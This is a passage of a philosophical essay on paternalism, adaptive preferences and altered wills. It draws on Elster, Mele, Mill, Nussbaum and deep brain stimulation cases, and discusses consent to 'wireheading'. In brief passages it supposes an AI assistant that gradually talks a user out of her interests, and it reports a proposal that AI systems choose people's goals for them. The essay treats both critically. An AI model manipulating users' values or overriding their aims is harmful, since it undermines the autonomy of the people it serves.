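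Brune's argument shows that capabilities and functionings can't be cleanly separated, but not that anyone must compel people to function. Most people form aims without help from the government. The government can offer classes and company to those who don't, and this isn't paternalist on Claassen's definition as long as they can refuse.

Brune also points out that what people do now affects what they can do later. He describes activists who use their political freedom to save a marsh from a road, and so keep their freedom to live in contact with nature. Choices can also narrow a person's possibilities. A violinist who has practised for six hours a day since she was ten may now be unable to care much about anything except music, though nobody has wronged her. A government that tried to keep *V* from ever shrinking would have to discourage people from devoting themselves to one pursuit in this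 way.

### Who decides how much is enough

Someone therefore has to decide how small *V* may become before the government gets involved. If an official requires everyone to be able to come to want at least three of the eight pursuits, the violinist fails. But if the threshold is low enough for the violinist to pass, a woman would also pass after a machine had destroyed her ability to care about all but one of the pursuits.

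Claassen instead ties the threshold to its purpose. Each person should have whatever capabilities she needs to develop navigational agency, but not what the Notre Dame review calls "super-navigational agency". This is less arbitrary than a number, but the official must still judge whether the violinist could take up a different way of life if she had to.

Brune's analysis implies that the internal and external sides of a capability each need their own threshold, because they can vary independently to some extent. Opening ten more choirs in a town wouldn't help a woman who can't care about music, and someone who can't leave her house would gain little from being able to love all eight pursuits.

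Who sets these thresholds also matters. Sen would leave the matter to public discussion, but sociable voters might set a threshold that the recluse with his mosses could never meet. Jansson notes the general worry that a majority may suppress values it doesn't share. Mitelut and colleagues would increasingly have AI systems evaluate people's agency, because they expect the effects of advanced AI to become too complex for people to predict. As a practical start, they suggest that systems check their own actions against basic human rights. They also think it quite feasible that AI systems that chose people's goals for them would be safer, and do more for their well-being, than systems that pursued the goals people chose. But a system with the power to decide that someone had too few aims, and to give her more, would be as paternalistic as the one that made the recluse go to the pub.

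On Claassen's definition, though, a threshold becomes paternalist only when officials use it to overrule somebody, for example by making the violinist attend classes in other subjects. A threshold that only determines what a government must offer doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty. The objection to it is instead that it rests on a controversial view of what people need.

A rule for AI systems would avoid most of these difficulties. It could forbid a system from reducing what its users are able to care about, and investigators could enforce it by examining what the system did to its users. They would not have to judge how rich anyone's inner life ought to be, so Carter would have less reason to object. The rule would need some limit on how much a system may influence its users, like the one in the simulation, but that limit would restrict the system without requiring anyone to judge whether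 the violinist has enough aims.

Such a rule would override the choice of an adult who wanted the system to reduce her aims. Nussbaum offers little guidance here. She would refuse to enforce a slavery contract, but she thinks the capability approach is often little help in deciding how to treat adults who use hard drugs or take up dangerous sports, and she leaves many of those cases to the political process.

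## Telling a changed mind from an altered will

A week after the procedure, a man who had asked a machine to remove his interests would look much like the woman whose interests a machine removed without her consent. Both would be content, do very little and say they preferred it. The same would be true of people who had only changed their minds, such as the woman's neighbour. Whichever target a government adopts, its officials need a way to tell these people apart.

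### Five people who use few of their options

Suppose an official visits five people in one town. A monk entered his monastery at thirty after years of thought, and would leave if he lost his faith. A severely depressed man lost interest in everything a year ago and wishes he hadn't. A poor widow has only two of the eight pursuits open to her, because her in-laws won't let her go out alone, and she says she never cared for the other six. The other two are the woman in the eight-option example and a man who asked for the same procedure, knowing exactly what it would do. Everyone except the widow has all eight pursuits open. We can assume that neither of the wireheaded people can regain interest in the pursuits they lost interest in.

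| Person | Capabilities | Achieved functionings | Exercised agency | Practical reason and motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monk | No problem | Problem | No problem, since he lives by his own plan | No problem |
| The depressed man | No problem, unless his illness counts as a lost ability | Problem | Problem | Problem, perhaps a temporary one |
| The resigned widow | Problem | Problem | Unclear, since she does what she now wants within limits that others set | Unclear, since she might want more if she could have it |
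| The woman wireheaded without consent | No problem | Problem | Problem with how the change came about | Problem |
| The man wireheaded at his own request | No problem | Problem | No problem with how the change came about, though he directs little now | Problem |

An official who tracks only people's options finds fault with the widow's situation and nobody else's. If he tracks functionings, he finds fault with all five, including the monk's, but he would overlook agency achievement. *Reasoning About Development* (Wells 2013) illustrates the difference by applying Sen's categories to Gandhi's 1932 fast. Gandhi was poorly nourished, so his wellbeing achievement was low. But he was fasting against untouchability, and his agency achievement included a short-lived rapprochement with his rival B. R. Ambedkar.

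The two wireheaded people's minds are now alike, so the last column distinguishes them from the monk but not from each other. Exercised agency does distinguish them if the official asks how far each person directed the change. To answer that, he needs to know which changes count as a person's own.

### Wants that shrink to fit

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster described the widow's condition in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. In what Elster calls adaptive preference formation, a person's wants shrink to fit what she can get, through a process she neither chooses nor notices. He contrasts this with character planning, in which people like the monk deliberately train themselves to want less, as Stoics and Buddhists do.

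Elster thought that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when circumstances change, whereas people don't usually unlearn what experience has taught them. An official could therefore open the other six pursuits to the widow and see whether she takes any up. If she does, her indifference was probably adaptive. If she doesn't, the official learns less, because a forty-year habit may persist after its cause is gone.

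Elster also argues that necessity cannot have shaped a person's want if she is free to do what she wants, free not to do it, and aware of both freedoms. The woman meets this condition, since she knows that the choir would take her back. Her wish to stay at home is therefore not sour grapes, but it could still have gone wrong in other ways.

Sen cares less about the mechanism than about what satisfaction can hide, as in the case of his contented poor man. He cites a 1944 survey in Bengal, the year after a great famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Checking people's health and opportunities directly would reveal the widows' situation without anyone having to decide which of their wants are authentic, but it would reveal nothing about the woman.

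The philosopher Serene Khader thinks it is often a mistake to look for damaged autonomy. A mother who eats last so that her sons can eat first may be reasoning well about bad options. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader instead questions a preference if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, if the person formed it in conditions bad for flourishing, and if we would expect her to give it up in better ones. She wants development workers to discuss such preferences with the people who have them rather than overrule them.

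The widow's indifference meets all three criteria. The monk's preferences don't, because he formed and kept them in good conditions. But the woman has also lived in good conditions throughout, and she shows no sign of changing her mind. We could count the machine itself as a bad condition for flourishing. That seems right, but it relies on a prior judgement about what the machine did to her.

Appeals to flourishing also carry a risk for people who are just unusual. Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who writes on disability, has objected that outsiders too readily dismiss disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as adaptation. An official with a firm idea of flourishing could dismiss the monk's satisfaction in the same way.

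### Values that arrive overnight

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the American philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a case in which a person's will has been altered, but nothing about her present mind or circumstances reveals it. Ann and Beth are gifted philosophers at the same university. Ann works extraordinarily hard because over the years she has come to value philosophy above nearly everything else. Beth has other interests and publishes less. Their dean wants more from Beth, so he has psychologists find out what drives Ann, and then has brainwashers give Beth the same values overnight and erase the ones that compete with them. Beth wakes up eager to work. She examines her new values and wholeheartedly approves of them.

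Ann and Beth now match in every respect that a test of their present values could detect. Mele holds that Ann is nevertheless autonomous with respect to those values and Beth is not, so autonomy must depend partly on history. Roughly, he counts a person as compelled to have a value when

- it came to her by a route that bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life
- she is practically unable to get rid of it
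- she did not arrange the bypassing herself
- none of her other attitudes, past or present, support it, setting aside any that someone implanted in the same way.

If we treat indifference like a value, the woman's indifference meets all four conditions. The monk's simplicity doesn't, because he reached it by thinking. Restoring the woman's love of singing would bypass her control, as the brainwashing did, but by Mele's last condition she would not be compelled to have that love, because she used to have attitudes that supported singing.

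The conditions are less helpful for changes that are slow or shallow. An assistant that talks a woman out of her pursuits over ten years, with a plausible reason each time, may never bypass her judgement. If the woman in the example could still reason her way back to caring about music, she isn't practically stuck with her indifference and so isn't compelled in Mele's sense, even though a machine altered her mind without her consent. The conditions may not cover the widow either, because her family shaped her wants while she was growing up, before she had much judgement to bypass.

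John Christman, another philosopher of autonomy, proposed in 1991 that we ask whether the person would have resisted the process if she had paid attention to it. The woman certainly would have resisted it beforehand. If she learns about it now, she may say it doesn't bother her.

### Asking before, after or both

Doctors can ask patients how they experience some changes. Deep brain stimulation, which sends a current through electrodes implanted in the brain, is mostly used to treat movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, but it can also alter a person's mood and character. In *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) point out that a divorce or a partner's death can also change how people understand themselves. They think the ethical question is whether patients find the change disruptive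 or liberating, not just whether it occurs.

*Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* describes a study by de Haan and colleagues of people who had deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some felt that it had helped them become more themselves, while others thought it had caused specific changes in behaviour that were alien to them.

Asking afterwards works as long as some part of the person can still object. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's standard example of deficient autonomy is the unwilling addict, who craves a drug but wishes he didn't. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* applies this example to brain stimulation. The depressed man resembles the addict because he wishes he cared about things, but the woman has no such wish. A machine that can remove her interests can presumably also make her find the change liberating.

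The forum essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* argues for something close to giving priority to the attitudes people had before a change. It uses a thought experiment adapted from Arneson, in which a happily married man devoted to philosophy and mountain biking could take a pill that would replace all his desires with a passion for reading about science. If he took it, he would abandon his old life and be even happier. He would rather not take it, but once he had, he wouldn't want to go back.

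According to the essay, the later Arneson's happiness gives the present Arneson no reason to swallow the pill. If he refuses, the later attitudes will never exist, so they can't be frustrated. The essay calls this a preference-affecting view, which favours satisfying the preferences people have and is neutral about creating preferences in order to satisfy them. Arneson himself is more relaxed about such a pill. He thinks that if a friend took one by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake.

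The essay's argument is convincing before anyone takes the pill, but much weaker afterwards. Once Arneson has his passion for science, an antidote would frustrate an attitude he actually has. The woman, too, already wants a quiet life by the time anyone finds her, so we can use the argument to condemn what the machine did, but not to decide whether to undo it.

We can't always defer to earlier attitudes either. A boy who thinks chess is a waste of time may love it at twenty, and that change does him no wrong. If we required approval both before and after a change, we would rule out the woman's procedure, the young man's love of chess, and the monk's vocation if he had laughed at monks as a student.

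Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, judge authenticity by a person's values over time and draw on an account of autonomy as coherence. This is a promising way to defend the chess player, whose new interest probably grew out of other things he valued. The woman's indifference has no such connection with her past. After twenty years, though, it would have a long history of its own and fit everything else about her life.

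### A choice made at one setting

Doctors in the Netherlands faced a version of this problem with a patient whose competence depended on the setting of his brain stimulator. Leentjens and colleagues (2004), in *Manipulation of mental competence*, describe a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who had received electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, three years earlier. The stimulation had made him manic, and a mood stabilizer didn't help. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and he was no longer competent to make decisions.

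When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood returned to normal and he regained his insight and judgement, but his movement worsened so much that he was bedridden. No setting in between gave him both an acceptable mental state and acceptable movement. Leentjens and colleagues explained in 2017 that the margin between too little and too much stimulation had narrowed as his disease progressed.

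That left him a choice between living in a nursing home, with a clear mind but unable to get out of bed, and living in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself fairly well. After a thorough ethical evaluation, his doctors discussed the choice with him while he was not being stimulated, because they considered him competent only in that state. He chose stimulation and the psychiatric ward, and in accordance with his wishes he was legally committed to a long-stay ward.

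We don't know that he wanted the mania. Meier and D'Sa (2025) say in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* that he gave up his competence to be relieved of his parkinsonism, which suggests that he accepted the mania so that he could move. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggests that he may have felt authentic when stimulated and alienated when he wasn't. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls her reading speculative, since it rests on her interpretation of the case and not on anything the patient said.

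The case shows that doctors may honour a competent person's decision to become incompetent. It doesn't show that they should do so when the alternative is an ordinary healthy life, because this man's alternative was being bedridden with a severe illness. The case is also easier than the woman's in one respect, because he was competent in only one of his two states, so his doctors knew which of his answers to follow.

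### Switching back and asking again

The woman is competent in both states. In England and Wales, a person has the capacity to make a decision if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate her choice. She could do all of this when deciding whether to rejoin the choir. Meier and D'Sa distinguish an intervention that makes a patient competent or incompetent from one that changes what a competent patient chooses. Their example of the second is Ruth, an imagined patient with bowel cancer and a stimulator that lowers her mood. She refuses a difficult operation that might prolong her life when the stimulator is on, but feels able to face it when the stimulator is off.

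They propose asking such patients in both states. If the answers agree, nothing more needs doing. If they disagree, Meier and D'Sa suggest five ways to proceed, and each runs into trouble if we apply it to the woman:

- **Follow the person's usual state.** This favours her old interests for now. After enough years of contentment, it would favour the quiet life.
- **Follow the latest answer.** Whoever controls the order of the questions would control the result.
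- **Follow the earliest answer.** This protects her from the machine, but it would also hold the monk to whatever he thought as a student.
- **Show her the reasons she gave in the other state.** She could read her old explanation of why music matters and find it unmoving, just as her restored self might find the case for idleness absurd.
- **Change the options until both answers agree.** She might accept a quiet life with an occasional concert in either state, but there may be no such overlap.

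Meier and D'Sa think the fourth method would probably give the most fine-grained assessment. It still leaves no neutral standpoint, because Ruth is always either under the stimulator's influence or not. Switching back also doesn't quite restore the earlier person, since she remembers what she thought in the meantime.

If someone restores the woman's interests and then asks her what she wants, she will probably favour singing for the same reason that she now favours staying at home. Her answers therefore can't settle the matter, but how the change happened can, because nobody had her permission to make it. The case for restoring her first is that the machine should not determine which of her two selves answers. She could then return to the quiet life if she still wanted it.

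This reasoning also shows why reversal can't be a general test for altered wills. If it were, an official could return the monk to his student opinions and ask whether he still wanted to become a monk, which would do to him what the machine did to the woman. The official needs evidence of interference before he proposes a reversal.

Such evidence is sometimes available without any theory of the true self. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old man who attacked his family and hospital staff two days after surgery. His doctors found that the aggression varied with the strength of the stimulation. Comparing a log of what an AI system did to a person with the dates her interests faded might similarly reveal a cause. The log would be less useful for a long relationship in which thousands of small suggestions had each had some effect.

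Even with good evidence, the woman's refusal would remain a problem. Meier and D'Sa insist that doctors may only inform a competent patient, discuss the options and make recommendations, and may not make her change her device. By that standard, nobody could restore the woman without her agreement. But their patients consented to having the device, whereas her present refusal comes from a procedure she never accepted. That is a reason to give her refusal less weight, though not to ignore it.

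### Whether consent settles the matter

The man who asked for the procedure passes most of these tests. He endorsed the change before and after, and he arranged the bypassing himself, so by Mele's conditions he is not compelled to be the way he is. If he was competent and well informed, an anti-paternalist would conclude that the choice was his. In *Policy Without Paternalism*, Begon (2013) defends a strictly anti-paternalist capability theory and tests it on two hard cases for that view, voluntary slavery and voluntary amputation. The libertarian Robert Nozick went further and thought that a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery.

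John Stuart Mill disagreed about voluntary slavery, although he opposed paternalism almost everywhere else. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that we let a person run his own life because we value his liberty. If he sells himself into slavery, he gives up all future use of that liberty, which defeats the purpose of leaving the decision to him. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require that he be "free not to be free".

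Mill's argument against slavery contracts applies to wireheading if the man will never again form an aim. But it may also rule out letting a competent patient refuse life-saving treatment, since she too gives up all future use of her liberty, and most liberals would let her refuse. Mill could answer that she isn't asking anyone to hold her to an agreement while she lives, whereas a court that enforced a slavery contract would be using force against a living man who might want to leave.

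That answer weakens the comparison with wireheading, because the wireheaded man never wants to leave, so nobody has to chain him up or fetch him back. A liberal who objects to slavery mainly because of the enforcement has little to object to here. But the man's contentment also makes the procedure more complete than slavery, because he has given up even the wish to escape, which a slave who hates his condition can keep while he waits for a chance.

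Nussbaum's reason for interfering doesn't depend on enforcement. She thinks interference will frequently be justified when adults, "apparently without coercion, want to sign away a major capability in a permanent way" (quoted by Begon). According to Begon, Nussbaum would prohibit practices including voluntary enslavement, suicide, drug use and female genital cutting on this ground. Begon would not endorse these prohibitions. Nussbaum's later writing is more hesitant about prohibiting drugs, so it would be unsafe to infer a ban on wireheading from her list.

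Like the comparison with slavery, her objection is weak if the man could still form new interests. Even if he couldn't, its strength depends on the word "permanent", just as Mill's argument depends on the man giving up all *future* use of his liberty. Neither argument is strong against a procedure that lasts a month.

### Waiting, trying it and coming back

A waiting period is the mildest restriction, and it mainly protects people whose request comes from a passing state of mind. Suppose 100 people ask for the procedure. Sixty have wanted it for years, and forty are in a low mood that has an even chance of lifting each month. After six months, we would expect fewer than one of the forty to still be in that mood (40 × 1/64 ≈ 0.6). The other sixty would have to wait six months, but they would not be refused. A waiting period is less useful against a depression that lasts for years, so a doctor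 would still need to check for long-term depression.

People could try wireheading for a month, return to their ordinary state automatically and then decide. This seems clearly better than deciding without a trial, because it gives them information that no description can. But if the procedure works by adding an overwhelming pleasure, the decision would be less neutral than it looks, because they may remember the pleasure and crave it, as the woman with the electrode in her thalamus did. If the procedure removes motives instead, they may remember only a calm month in which nothing seemed to matter. That memory is less likely to overpower their judgement, though they may not learn much from it either.

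Guaranteed reversal would let the man have his old motives back whenever he asked, which would seem to answer Mill and Nussbaum. But someone who wants nothing he lacks has no reason to ask, so he could hold this right for forty years without coming close to using it. The right would enlarge his capability set without changing his life. An official who saw that nobody used it might conclude that everyone was satisfied with the procedure.

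The return would therefore have to be automatic. Suppose a man of 40 expects to live to 85 and agrees to spend one week of each year in his ordinary state, after which he must ask again if he wants to resume wireheading. If he never changes his mind, he gives up 45 weeks of it, or just under a year. If the procedure was a mistake by his own ordinary standards, he loses about one year instead of 45. Counting every week equally, the arrangement is worth having if he thinks the chance of such a mistake is more than about 2%. He could reasonably accept it for himself without anyone persuading him that wireheading is bad.

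When the week comes round, the wireheaded man may say, calmly and with full knowledge of the agreement, that he would rather stay as he is. Bringing him back would hold him to an earlier promise against his present will, as a court would if it enforced a slavery contract. Unlike a slavery contract, which closes off a man's later choices, this agreement restores his ability to make them and lets him return to contentment a week later. This makes enforcement much easier to justify, but a consistent opponent of hard paternalism could still object that a competent man has refused.

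The Dutch patient had a partial version of this protection. He could not competently ask to leave his manic state, but his doctors could in principle reduce the stimulation and ask him again, though he would have been bedridden each time he answered. Meier and D'Sa warn that switching off a stimulator that treats a psychiatric illness can cause extreme distress or make a patient dangerous. For some people, then, regular checks would be much worse than an inconvenient week.

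No one can fully guarantee that patients can return to their earlier state either. Meier and D'Sa note that scarring from the electrodes is permanent, and that initially reversible effects may become less so after long stimulation, though nobody knows how long. They think patients should hear about this risk while the effects can still be reversed, which suggests that the first checks should come early. Patients who stay on stimulation for many years may also lose parts of their old lives, such as a place in a choir, which probably won't be kept open for twenty years even if it can be for one.
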